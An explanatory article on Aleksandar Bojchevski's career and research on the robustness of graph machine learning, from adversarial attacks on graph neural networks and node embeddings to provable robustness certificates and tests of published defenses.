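# Aleksandar Bojchevski: career and research from Munich to Cologne

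## Doctoral research in Munich: learning from unreliable graphs, 2017–2019

Aleksandar Bojchevski is a computer scientist who studies how far people can trust machine learning models when the data is noisy or somebody has tampered with it. Most of his work concerns models for networks, such as social networks or citations between scientific papers. He earned his doctorate under Stephan Günnemann at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) in 2020 and joined the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in September 2021. He is now a full professor at the University of Cologne, where he leads the Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab.

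He comes from North Macedonia, as Theobald reported in *It's a small world* (2022), an interview for CISPA's website. According to his TUM profile, he earned a bachelor's degree in informatics in Skopje (2009–2013), then a master's degree with honors in Munich (2013–2015) on a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service. His first research was on text. He wrote his master's thesis on recognizing the names of biomedical entities, in the group of the bioinformatician Burkhard Rost. The *Aleksandar Bojchevski* page on dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists two papers he wrote with Rost, on nala (2017), a tool that finds mutations described in ordinary language, and LocText (2018), which extracts the locations of proteins from articles.

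For his doctorate he moved to Günnemann's Data Analytics and Machine Learning group, where the German Research Foundation (DFG) was funding a project on the robustness of graph methods. The DFG's final report on the project, *Robust Data Mining of Large-Scale Attributed Graphs*, covers attacks that expose weaknesses, models that withstand corrupted data, and mathematical guarantees. Bojchevski published on all three. Günnemann co-wrote all his graph papers from these years. Oleksandr Shchur and Daniel Zügner worked with him on a graph generator, and Shchur also worked with him on a study of how researchers evaluate graph models. Johannes Gasteiger, who then published as Johannes Klicpera, led their joint work on PageRank and later worked with him on guarantees. TUM now lists Shchur, Zügner and Gasteiger as alumni of the group.

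### Graphs and fake accounts

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a social network, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge, and a node may have features such as age or education. Node classification means predicting a label for each node when only some labels are available. A graph neural network (GNN) makes these predictions from a node's own features and those of the nodes connected to it. One layer adds information from the node's direct neighbors, a second layer from the neighbors' neighbors, and so on. A node embedding is a short list of numbers that represents a node, learned so that related nodes get similar lists. Embeddings are more general-purpose, since an analyst can feed them to any ordinary classifier or compare two of them to guess whether an edge is missing.

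In his dissertation, *Machine Learning on Graphs in the Presence of Noise and Adversaries*, Bojchevski (2020) illustrates the danger with a social network that uses a model to tell real users from bots. The bots' owner could befriend many real users and write convincing profiles, but this takes a lot of resources. A less demanding approach is to set a limit of B changes and have a computer search for the few friendships and profile edits that make the model classify a bot as a real user. Each change is called a perturbation. The owner does not have to change the bot's own account, because the model's prediction for an account also depends on the accounts around it.

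The owner of the bots can alter the network before the platform trains its model on it, which is called a poisoning attack, or change the data that an already trained model receives, which is called an evasion attack. Poisoning is easier on graphs than on most data. With images, an attacker usually has to get at the labeled training examples. A graph model typically trains on the whole network, including the nodes without labels, so a few false friendships anywhere may affect what it learns.

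A graph can be wrong even if nobody has maliciously altered it. An edge may mean that two people declared a friendship, or that they exchanged at least ten messages, which is an arbitrary threshold. "The graph is never completely correct," Bojchevski told Theobald. It was not obvious in advance whether the links between nodes would reduce or increase the harm from corrupted attributes. In his own experiments, Bojchevski found both effects. Neighbors could compensate for a node's corrupted attributes, but the node's errors could also spread to them.

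### Robust clustering and uncertain embeddings

His first graph paper, written with Yves Matkovic and Günnemann for the KDD conference in 2017, aimed to protect spectral clustering, a standard way of sorting data points into groups, from noise. Spectral clustering links each point to its nearest neighbors, which gives a graph with adjacency matrix A. It then forms the Laplacian L = D − A, where the diagonal matrix D holds each node's number of edges, and takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each point k coordinates, which a simple algorithm uses to group the points. But a little noise creates edges between groups. On a toy dataset of three crescents, spectral clustering recovered the groups at a noise level of 0.7 but not at 0.9.

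Robust spectral clustering splits the observed graph into two parts, A = Aᵍ + Aᶜ, a clean graph and a sparse set of corruptions. It looks for the clean graph and the coordinates H together, by minimizing

Tr(Hᵀ L(Aᵍ) H)

while removing at most θ edges and leaving every node at least m neighbors. The trace is small when few edges cross between groups. The algorithm alternates between two steps. With the graph fixed, it computes the eigenvectors. With the eigenvectors fixed, it scores every edge by Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², where hᵢ and hⱼ are the coordinates of the two endpoints, and removes the edges with the highest scores. An edge is suspicious, in other words, if it joins two nodes that the current embedding places far apart.

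The method worked well when the corruption was known. In an artificial graph with 1,261 false edges, a tenth of the total, the first 1,200 or so edges it deleted were almost all false, and it eventually removed about 96% of the false edges. On real data the gains varied. Bojchevski scored how well the results agreed with the true groups, with 1 as the maximum. The score rose from 0.46 to 0.61 on a banknote dataset and from 0.70 to 0.78 on a sample of handwritten digits, but stayed at 0.82 on another set of digits. The simplest version also starts to delete good edges if the user sets θ too high. Bojchevski later added that Gu and colleagues had posed essentially the same optimization problem for the standard Laplacian, calling it link selection. He had missed their paper because its vocabulary was so different.

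In *Deep Gaussian Embedding of Graphs*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2017) kept the edges and modeled the uncertainty, a less drastic approach than deleting edges. Their method, Graph2Gauss, represents each node as a Gaussian distribution, with a mean for its position and a variance for how uncertain that position is. If a paper's text points to one research community and its citations to another, the distribution can widen to reflect the conflict, which a single point cannot express.

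A neural network turns a node's attributes into the mean and variance. Training relies on a ranking: seen from any node i, its direct neighbors should lie closer than nodes two steps away, and those closer than nodes three steps away. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Writing Eᵢⱼ for the divergence between nodes i and j, training minimizes the sum of

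Eᵢⱼ² + exp(−Eᵢⱼ′)

over all triples in which j is nearer to i in the graph than j′. The first term pulls near nodes in and the second pushes far nodes away. Once training is over, the network needs only a node's attributes, so it can place a newcomer that has no edges yet.

In link prediction tests, which involve telling hidden edges from pairs of nodes with no edge, Graph2Gauss scored 98.0 on Cora-ML, a network of machine learning papers, against 96.7 for the best competitor. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 50 and a perfect result is 100. When Bojchevski hid a tenth of the nodes and then had the method predict their links, it scored 90.9, compared with 76.0 for a plain classifier on the attributes. The variances were higher for nodes whose surroundings mixed many topics, although the method was not given the topic labels.

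He was later less positive about some aspects of the method. It always gives two nodes with identical attributes identical embeddings, wherever they are in the graph. Ranking over many steps, one of its claimed advantages, made little difference because two steps were usually enough on these datasets.

### Generating graphs from random walks

Besides robustness, the group studied how to generate realistic networks. Older generators build in a chosen property, such as the number of edges per node, and tend to miss others. In *NetGAN*, Bojchevski, Shchur and colleagues (2018) investigated whether a model could produce realistic networks without researchers specifying in advance what makes a network realistic. Bojchevski, Shchur and Zügner contributed equally to the paper.

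NetGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and a second learns to tell them from real examples. Here the examples are random walks, sequences of 16 nodes obtained by moving along the edges of a single real graph. Walks have two advantages over the full table of node pairs. They do not depend on how the nodes are numbered, and they avoid computation on the vast majority of pairs, which have no edge. After training, the generator produces many walks, and the program counts how often each pair of nodes occurs in succession and draws the edges of a new graph in proportion to those counts.

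On Cora-ML, NetGAN had the best average rank over a set of graph statistics. Its best-connected node had 233 edges, compared with 240 in the original graph. It reproduced triangles less accurately, with 1,588 compared with 2,814, and 52% of the generated edges were copies of real ones. To test whether copying explained the result, Bojchevski and colleagues kept the copied edges and shuffled the others. The statistics moved far from the original, which showed that the model had learned something about the remaining structure. In link prediction, NetGAN beat all competitors on the small Citeseer network, but on the full Cora network of 18,800 papers it scored only 84.8, even with 100 million walks, while an established embedding method scored 98.5.

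### APPNP: predict first, then spread

The most widely applicable idea of the period concerned the reach of GNNs. The graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling published in 2017, normally has two layers, so a prediction draws only on nodes up to two steps away. Adding layers helps only up to a point, because each layer averages over neighbors. After many layers, the result depends on the graph as a whole and hardly at all on the starting node, a problem called oversmoothing.

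Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, took their cure from personalized PageRank, a score of how close other nodes are to a given node. It comes from a random walk that keeps restarting at that node, and the restarts stop the walk from forgetting its origin. Their model, APPNP, first applies an ordinary neural network f to each node's features X separately, and then spreads the resulting predictions H through the graph:

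Z⁽⁰⁾ = H = f(X)

Z⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − α) Â Z⁽ᵏ⁾ + α H

Â is the adjacency matrix after adding an edge from every node to itself and rescaling by each node's number of edges, and α is the restart probability. With α = 0.1, each step gives the neighborhood a weight of 0.9 and the node's original prediction a weight of 0.1. A final function turns the result into class probabilities. With infinitely many steps, Z would converge to α(I − (1 − α)Â)⁻¹H, where the matrix multiplying H contains the personalized PageRank scores. In this limit, walks of length k have weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, so influence fades with distance at a rate the user can set through α. In practice, ten steps were enough.

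The spreading step has no parameters to train, so the model can use information from more distant nodes without adding parameters. Training still runs through both stages, so the neural network learns to make predictions that are useful after spreading.

| Model (accuracy in %) | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed | Microsoft Academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, original settings | 73.5 | 82.3 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
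| GCN, tuned | 75.4 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| N-GCN (several GCNs combined) | 74.3 | 82.3 | 77.4 | 92.9 |
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 75.4 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 91.2 |
| APPNP | 75.7 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 93.3 |

These are averages over 100 runs for each model and dataset. APPNP had the highest accuracy on every dataset, beating the best rival by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, and Klicpera and colleagues found the differences statistically significant. But the margins are small, and on Citeseer careful tuning of the older GCN gained 1.9 points, far more than the new model did. In the experiment that tests the idea most directly, accuracy collapsed as the number of steps grew when α was 0, but rose and then held steady when α was 0.1. The advantage over GCN was also larger when few nodes had labels, as expected if reach was the reason. An average training pass took about 25% longer than for GCN.

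### How much a ranking depends on the split

The tuned GCN in that table pointed to a wider problem, which *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme, Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018) addressed. Researchers were testing new models on the same three citation networks and, worse, on the same fixed division of each into training, validation and test nodes. They also tended to train their own models more carefully than the competing ones.

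The simplest experiment in the study compared four models on the standard split and then on one other random split of the same size. On the standard split, GAT was the most accurate on Cora and CiteSeer, and GCN on PubMed. On the new split, GCN was the most accurate on Cora and CiteSeer, and a model called MoNet on PubMed. GCN's accuracy on PubMed fell from 79.0% to 69.5% when only the split changed, a much larger difference than the gaps between models that papers were reporting as progress.

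Shchur and colleagues then ran every model on eight datasets, four of them new, using the same training procedure, with 100 random splits and 20 random starting points for each split. The plain GCN had the best average rank, but the instability of the rankings deserves more weight than that result. On five of the eight datasets, the top three models were within one percentage point of each other. GAT's average was poor partly because of rare failures, such as the 138 of its 2,000 runs on one dataset that ended below 40% accuracy. GNNs consistently beat methods that used only the attributes or only the edges.

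*Graph as a feature* (2024) cites the effect of the data split on model rankings as a reason to test on a broad range of real networks. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2023) found a similar problem in link prediction, where there was no agreed split or measure for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

### Poisoning node embeddings

By 2018 Zügner, Amir Akbarnejad and Günnemann had shown that small changes to a graph could fool a GCN. Their attack used the labels to find changes that pushed a node towards the wrong class. Node embeddings have no labels to exploit, and it was unclear whether they would be as easy to damage. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) found that they were vulnerable too, in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, presented at ICML in 2019. Their main target was DeepWalk, a popular method that samples random walks and gives similar embeddings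 to nodes that occur near each other in them.

The attacker may add or remove f edges and wants the embeddings to come out as badly as possible. But the victim trains after the attack, and will find the best embeddings that the altered graph allows. That makes the problem one of optimization on two levels:

choose the graph A′ that maximizes L(A′, Z\*), where Z\* is the embedding that minimizes L(A′, Z).

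L is the training loss, which is high when the embeddings are poor. Solving this directly would mean retraining DeepWalk for every possible set of edge changes. Following the slope of the loss does not work either, because sampling a random walk is not a smooth operation.

Two steps make the problem manageable. The first removes the inner level. Qiu and colleagues had shown that DeepWalk in effect compresses a certain matrix, computed directly from the graph, into K dimensions. The loss of the best possible embedding can therefore be computed without any training, as the square root of the sum of the squared singular values that the compression discards. The attacker now only has to find edges that make this loss large.

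The second step avoids recomputing those values for each candidate edge. Eigenvalue perturbation theory estimates how the eigenvalues of a matrix move when the matrix changes slightly. If λ is an eigenvalue of the graph and u its eigenvector (in the sense that Au = λDu), then changing the edge between nodes i and j shifts λ by approximately

Δλ = w(2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)),

where w is +1 for adding the edge and −1 for removing it. This takes a handful of multiplications. The attack scores its candidates in this way and takes the f best. It involves further shortcuts, among them leaving out a logarithm that DeepWalk's matrix contains, but the estimates still had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss in a test on Cora-ML. A cruder version based on gradients managed 0.11. The same theory had already served in one variant of robust spectral clustering, where the aim was to find harmful edges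 and take them out.

In Bojchevski's experiments on a network of political blogs, adding 6% more edges, about 1,000 links, lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the embeddings by more than 23%. Removing edges from that network did much less harm. On Cora-ML, the general attack outperformed the strongest simple rule by up to about 5%. Attacks on a chosen node were more effective. When allowed three more changes than the node had edges, they led to the wrong label for 78% of nodes on average, compared with 34% for random changes. The harmful edges did not stand out by how central they were or how well connected their endpoints were, so a defender could not use such simple measures to filter them out.

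These results assume an attacker who knows the data and the method, which suits a worst-case analysis but tends to overestimate the damage in practice. The transfer experiments relax the assumption about the method. Bojchevski removed edges chosen to hurt DeepWalk and then trained other models on the altered graph. On Citeseer, removing 500 edges (13.6%) cut the classification score by 10.2% for node2vec, a related embedding method, and by 8.6% for a GCN. On Cora-ML, the GCN's score fell by 3.3% after 250 removals but by only 2.3% after 500, and removing the most central edges instead did more harm at 250. The attack thus seems to transfer well between embedding methods but less dependably to GNNs.

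The first preprint on this attack dates from September 2018. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* followed in October. It attacked embeddings through link prediction and also found that the changes carried over from one method to another. Both studies left effective defenses to future work.

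## Proofs of robustness: the dissertation and the postdoctoral year, 2019–2021

By 2019, some defenses for graph models removed suspicious edges, and others trained the model on attacked data so that it learned to classify such data correctly. But researchers could test a defense only against known attacks, and new attacks kept breaking defenses that had looked sound. Bojchevski calls this a "cat-and-mouse game" in his dissertation, and he later tested published graph defenses at CISPA. From 2019 he worked mainly on robustness certificates, which avoid this problem. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated limit can change a given prediction, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

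Such a proof usually concerns the margin, which is the model's score for the class it predicts minus its score for a rival class. The worst-case margin is the lowest margin an attacker can cause within the limit. If it is positive for every rival class, the prediction is safe. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, since an attacker who can switch 100 edges on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ graphs to choose from. Researchers therefore tend to compute a lower bound. If the bound is positive for every rival class, it still proves that the prediction is safe, but a negative bound doesn't establish whether the prediction is safe or not.

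### A certificate for PageRank models

Zügner and Günnemann had already published a certificate for GCNs, but it covered only changes to node attributes. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, provided the first one for changes to a GNN's edges. It applies to models that add up contributions from all nodes, weighted by personalized PageRank. One of these is a close variant of APPNP with infinitely many spreading steps. The margin for a node t, between its predicted class y and a rival class c, is then

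m(t) = Σᵥ πₜ(v) (Hᵥ,ᵧ − Hᵥ,꜀),

where πₜ(v) is the PageRank score of node v as seen from t, and Hᵥ,ᵧ is the neural network's score for class y at node v. An attacker who changes only edges can affect π but not H.

Suppose an account's PageRank weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for friend A and 0.2 for friend B. The network scores "real user" above "bot" by 1 point for the account and 2 points for A, but scores "bot" higher by 3 points for B. The margin is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5, so the model predicts a real user. If the attacker's edges shifted the friends' weights to 0.1 and 0.4, the margin would be −0.5 and the prediction would change to "bot".

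The analyst first decides which edges are fixed and which are fragile, meaning the attacker can add or remove them. A local budget limits how many edges starting at any one node can be changed, and a global budget limits the total across the graph.

When only local budgets limited the attacker, Bojchevski and Günnemann could compute the worst case exactly. They gave every node a reward equal to its contribution in favor of the rival class, and looked for the graph on which a random walk collects the most reward. Their algorithm starts from any allowed graph and computes each node's value, which is the expected reward of a walk starting there. Adding an edge to a node helps the attacker if the edge's endpoint has a higher value than the average of the node's current neighbors, and removing one helps if its endpoint has a lower value. For each node separately, the algorithm picks the most helpful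 changes that fit the node's budget. It then recomputes the values and repeats until nothing changes. This finds the worst-case graph because no node's budget depends on what the attacker does elsewhere. The same graph is the worst case for every target node, so one run for each pair of classes is enough to certify the whole network.

A global budget removes this independence, since a change at one node leaves fewer for the others. The problem becomes NP-hard. One special case is choosing the k new links that most increase a web page's PageRank. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore gave each fragile edge an on/off switch and relaxed the rule for counting switched edges, so that a change could use less than one unit of the budget. The result is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The attacker in this program is at least as strong as any real one, so the answer is a valid lower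 bound on the margin.

In tests on Cora-ML and Citeseer, the exact method took only a few seconds even with about 10,000 fragile edges. More nodes were certifiably robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them, and nodes surrounded by their own class were more likely to be certified. Raising the restart probability made more nodes robust and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. Bojchevski and Günnemann also trained the model with a penalty for worst-case margins that were too small. On Citeseer this increased the share of certified nodes by about 13% and slightly raised accuracy. These results probably overstate robustness, because the attacker could not touch a minimum spanning tree, a set of edges that keeps the graph connected.

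The global version required far more computation. In *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) compared their next method with it. They used the global version to certify only 50 nodes against edge removals because of the computation required, and left out edge additions, which had taken more than 12 hours.

### Randomized smoothing with two probabilities

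The new method works for any graph model because it needs only the model's predictions. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority prediction. Other researchers had developed the technique mostly for continuous data such as images, where the alteration is a little noise added to every pixel.

It is easiest to see why smoothing leads to a proof if the random alterations only delete edges. Say that smoothing deletes each edge with probability 0.4, and that an attacker removes r edges. In a share 0.4ʳ of the random copies of the original graph, those r edges are missing anyway, and these copies are distributed exactly like copies of the attacked graph. Let p be the share of all original copies that get the majority answer. In the worst case, all the other answers, a share of 1 − p, fall on the copies without the r edges.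 The error rate on the attacked graph is therefore at most

(1 − p) / 0.4ʳ,

and the majority answer is safe as long as this is below one half. With p = 0.99, the proof covers the removal of up to 4 edges. If smoothing deletes edges with probability 0.8 instead, and p is still 0.99, it covers up to 17. More noise gives a stronger guarantee, provided the model can still classify the noisy copies.

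Random additions make this difficult. Earlier methods for discrete data changed every entry with the same probability, whether or not it represented an edge. A network with 2,000 nodes and 5,000 edges has about 2 million possible edges, so flipping each one with probability 1% would delete about 50 real edges and add about 20,000 false ones. Bojchevski and colleagues instead used two probabilities, p₊ for adding an edge and p₋ for deleting one. With p₊ at 0.1%, the example network would get about 2,000 false edges, and p₋ could still be 40% or more.

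This choice also affects accuracy. In the dissertation, Bojchevski reports that a GCN on Cora-ML was 81.6% accurate without noise and 81.4% accurate with p₊ = 0.1% and p₋ = 40%. With p₊ = 1% and p₋ = 80%, accuracy fell to 63.9%.

The table shows how well separate probabilities worked for node attributes, which on Cora-ML are the words in a paper's abstract. It gives the largest number of deleted or added words for which the certificate still held, averaged over the nodes.

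| Smoothing method | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| One probability for both, 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Keeping a random 20% of the entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 1%, p₋ = 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 1%, p₋ = 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0%, p₋ = 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Bojchevski and colleagues also made the proofs faster to compute. When smoothing both adds and deletes, the proof has to account for every noisy graph and how much more likely it is to come from the original than from the attacked graph. They noticed that this ratio depends only on how many of the attacker's changed positions the noise has flipped. For an attack with r changes, they could therefore sort all noisy graphs into r + 1 groups. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues needed up to (d + 1)² groups, where d is the number of entries in the data. For ten changes to the example network, that means 11 groups instead of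 up to about 4 trillion.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the new calculation took 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 4 days for Lee and colleagues' method, and gave the same guarantees. These times exclude classifying the random copies, which both methods require and which takes considerable work. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies to certify graph models, but still certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML in under 25 minutes.

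Guarantees were weaker for changes to edges than for changes to attributes, especially against added edges. Most nodes have few edges, so an attacker can outweigh the real ones with a few false ones. GAT was the most robust of three models when attributes changed and APPNP when edges changed, but according to the paper, "none of the graph models are really robust". Certificates against deletion are useful when an attacker may have already added false edges. Deleting those edges would restore the true graph, so the certificate can show that the model would have made the same prediction on it.

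The method certified many more nodes against edge removals than the 2019 certificate did. Bojchevski and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is not entirely fair, because smoothing certifies the smoothed model and not the original one. The guarantee also holds only with 99% confidence, since p is estimated from samples. Because the method does not use information about how the model works, it cannot take advantage of facts such as the tendency of neighboring nodes to have the same label.

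### The dissertation

Bojchevski submitted his dissertation on 1 October 2020, and the informatics faculty accepted it on 24 November. The examiners were Günnemann and Stefanie Jegelka of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

It opens with Clever Hans, a horse that fascinated the German public in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. Hans was actually reacting to the body language of the people around him. Bojchevski warns that a model may likewise be right for the wrong reasons, and then fail unpredictably when the data changes a little.

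Each main chapter ends with a retrospective on what he had missed or would now do differently. For example, the 2019 algorithm finds both the worst-case margin and the edges an attacker should change. He realized that he could have used those edges as an attack, which would also have shown how far the lower bound for the global budget was from the true value. He writes that the 2020 work concentrated on GNNs "mostly for historical reasons", and that experiments on text could have given it more impact. He was still puzzled that smoothing the attributes slightly improved accuracy on graphs, since it usually does not on images.

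In the final chapter, Bojchevski draws lessons from across the work. One is that "joint or shared is better than separate." Robust spectral clustering, for instance, worked by learning the corruptions and the embedding together. He names the PageRank model as a notable exception, because separating prediction from spreading made it scalable and possible to certify efficiently. Another lesson is that methods are hard to evaluate fairly. In his link prediction tests, simple logistic regression had beaten some more advanced methods.

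His main open question was how to describe attackers realistically without making the mathematics intractable. His certificates mostly treated all changes as equally difficult for the attacker, although the account of a security-conscious user is presumably harder to manipulate than most. Real attackers control only some of the nodes, and some of their attempts fail. Defenders also respond, and attackers then adapt. He also thought his certificates were too pessimistic because they let the attacker use a different altered graph against each node.

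He recognized that robustness can also do harm. His example was PAICAN, a clustering method he had developed with Günnemann that can place a node in the right group even when its attributes or edges are wrong. If someone falsifies their social network profile to hide their political views, a robust method is more likely to infer those views anyway, and a dictator could use this to persecute opponents. He still expected robustness research to have a positive effect overall, but argued that nobody can design trustworthy systems without listening to the communities they affect most, which are often marginalized. The argument about PAICAN seems the more important of the two, since it applies to any method that can correct for false data, regardless of who falsified it or why.

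### One altered graph for all nodes

Bojchevski stayed in Munich as a postdoctoral researcher until he left for CISPA. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt et al., 2023), a paper from this time, addresses his complaint about pessimism by examining how many predictions are safe at the same time. Jan Schuchardt was the lead author, and Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann were his coauthors. They first presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2021.

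The usual approach was to certify each node separately and count the successes. Suppose a network has ten separate communities of 100 nodes each, and two edits inside a community are enough to change the predictions for all its nodes. An attacker with four edits can change any given prediction, so the separate certificates guarantee nothing. But four edits are enough for only two communities, so at least 800 of the 1,000 predictions must stay the same.

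Schuchardt and colleagues turned this reasoning into an optimization problem. For changes to attributes, let bₘ be the number of changes at node m, let ψₙₘ be 1 if node m can influence the prediction for node n and 0 otherwise, and let pₙ be the smallest number of changes at which the separate certificate for node n fails. The guaranteed number of safe predictions is the minimum of

Σₙ 1[Σₘ ψₙₘ bₘ < pₙ]

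over all ways of distributing the attacker's budget, where 1[…] counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. They relaxed this to a linear program so that they could solve it quickly. Any existing certificate can supply the numbers pₙ, including the one from 2020. The method can also limit how many nodes the attacker controls, another element that Bojchevski had found missing from his earlier work.

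Schuchardt and colleagues raised the average number of attribute changes they could certify on Citeseer from 7 to 351. They did not have to improve the model or the separate certificates, so most of the apparent weakness came from assuming an impossible attacker. The gain depends on locality. If every node can influence every other, all the ψₙₘ are 1 and the result is the same as counting separate certificates. Edge additions cause a similar difficulty because a new edge can let distant nodes influence a prediction, so the calculation has to include every node that could do so after any permitted attack.

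### Smoothing in high dimensions

Another postdoctoral paper dealt with a weakness of smoothing on continuous data such as images. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) had shown that, for many types of noise, the largest change one can certify shrinks as the data gets more dimensions, if the measure of a change gives extra weight to its largest components. The result implies no decline for ordinary Euclidean distance. In *Completing the Picture* (2021), Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues derived limits for Euclidean distance that hold for any noise distribution symmetric about the origin.

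*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024), which tries to ease the problem, gives one of these limits as approximately

r < 5R / √d,

where r is the certified distance and d the number of dimensions. R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains a share p of the noise, with p again the share of copies that get the majority answer.

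If every pixel gets Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ, the limit on the guarantee stays near 5σ despite the √d, because the total length of the noise also grows in proportion to √d. But the noise has to be much larger than the change it protects against, and the gap widens with dimension. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so a model would have to recognize it under noise at least about 11 times as large as the certified change.

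The theorem concerns continuous noise, so it does not cover random changes to edges, where size causes a different problem. With p₊ at 0.1%, each node gets about two false neighbors in a network of 2,000 nodes, but about 20 in a network of 20,000. To keep the noise tolerable, p₊ has to fall as the network grows, which makes guarantees against added edges harder to obtain.

### Very large graphs

The largest network in these certificate experiments, PubMed, had 19,717 nodes, far fewer than a commercial social network. Bojchevski had worked on larger networks with Klicpera, Günnemann, and Bryan Perozzi and other researchers at Google. Together they developed PPRGo, which they presented at KDD in 2020. PPRGo calculates approximate PageRank scores once, in advance, and keeps only the highest few for each node, whereas APPNP spreads predictions through the graph at every training step. On a graph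 with 12.4 million nodes, training the model and predicting every label took under two minutes on one machine.

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, presented at NeurIPS in 2021, extended the study of attacks and defenses to graphs over 100 times larger than in earlier work. Simon Geisler led the project, with Tobias Schmidt, Hakan Şirin, Zügner, Bojchevski and Günnemann. A network of a million nodes has about 500 billion possible edges, too many for an attack that has to score each one. The team's attack scores a random selection of these edges at a time, keeps the most damaging and replaces the rest with new ones. The team also found that the usual measures of damage are poor guides for such attacks, and that better ones could double an attack's strength.

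As a defense, they proposed the Soft Median. When a GNN averages over neighbors, a few false neighbors with extreme values can greatly distort the result. The Soft Median gives less weight to neighbors that are far from the median. It worked on both small and large graphs, but it had no certificate, so its robustness was again shown only against the attacks people had tried.

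## CISPA: testing defenses and starting a research group, 2021–2023

In September 2021 Bojchevski moved to Saarbrücken to join the faculty of CISPA and start his own research group. CISPA is a German national research center for cybersecurity, privacy and artificial intelligence, and belongs to the Helmholtz Association, an organization of large research institutes. In May, CISPA (2021) had announced him as one of eight new faculty members, who brought the total to 30. Another was Rebekka Burkholz, who came from Harvard and later worked with him on graph attention networks.

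In the March 2022 interview with Theobald, he said that his interests fit the direction CISPA was growing in, and that he could still help shape the place. The interview is also his fullest public account of what he means by trustworthy AI. He said that models for medicine and other high-stakes areas "must be absolutely trustworthy". He works on this by first breaking algorithms as an attacker would, then trying to harden them. Theobald presents his guarantees as a way to bypass the endless contest between attackers and defenders. He saw robustness as only one part of trustworthiness. He wanted to do much more on fairness, privacy, explainability and uncertainty, where he saw many unsolved problems, partly because people often can't reproduce the decisions of complex models.

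Even Bojchevski's own certificates fell short of the high standard set by "absolutely", and most published defenses offered no guarantee at all. His next project showed that some of those defenses gave little protection.

### Testing the published defenses

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) surveyed 49 defenses for GNNs and found a serious flaw in how people had tested them, although the literature had given the impression of steady progress. Felix Mujkanovic led the study with Simon Geisler, Günnemann and Bojchevski, who lists it among five selected publications on his website.

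The usual test was a transfer attack, in which a researcher trains an ordinary GCN, finds the edge changes that damage it most, and makes the same changes to the defended model's data. Passing this test only shows that the defense withstands changes aimed at a different model. An adaptive attack is designed against the defense being tested.

Jaccard-GCN, for example, deletes edges between nodes that have few attributes in common. Attacks on an ordinary GCN tend to link very different nodes, so Jaccard-GCN removes many of the false edges and looks robust. An attacker who knows the rule can choose false edges between nodes that are similar enough to pass.

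Many attacks use the slope of the model's loss. They assign each possible edge a number between 0 and 1, calculate which numbers to change to increase the loss most, change those slightly, and repeat. At the end they convert the numbers back into whole edges. An adaptive attack has to calculate the slope through the entire defended model. This fails if the defense contains a step with no useful slope, such as a sharp cut-off for keeping or deleting an edge. The attacker then has to approximate that step with a smooth one or build the rule into the search. Each defense therefore needs its own attack, which takes more work than reusing a standard one.

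Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defenses that covered the three main strategies. Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN clean the graph before training, while ProGNN learns a cleaner graph during training. RGCN, GNNGuard and the Soft Median change the model's architecture so that suspicious neighbors count for less. GRAND changes the training by using randomly altered data. Geisler, Günnemann and Bojchevski had helped develop the Soft Median, so they were also testing their own work.

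Most of the defenses were no better or only marginally better than an undefended model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that tests without adaptive attacks had overstated robustness by about 40%. Under attack, some defended models were even less accurate than a plain neural network that ignores the graph's edges.

The team also turned their altered graphs into a quick test for new defenses. A model that fails is not robust, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it.

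### Later tests by other researchers

In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), Hou, Feng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on most of the same defenses and came to much the same conclusion. The table gives some of their results for evasion attacks on individual nodes in Cora-ML. The attacker's budget is a percentage of the number of edges the target node has, so 20% allows one change for a node with five edges.

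| Accuracy on attacked nodes (in %) | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, ignores edges | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN, undefended | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| APPNP, undefended | 84.7 | 50.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| ProGNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
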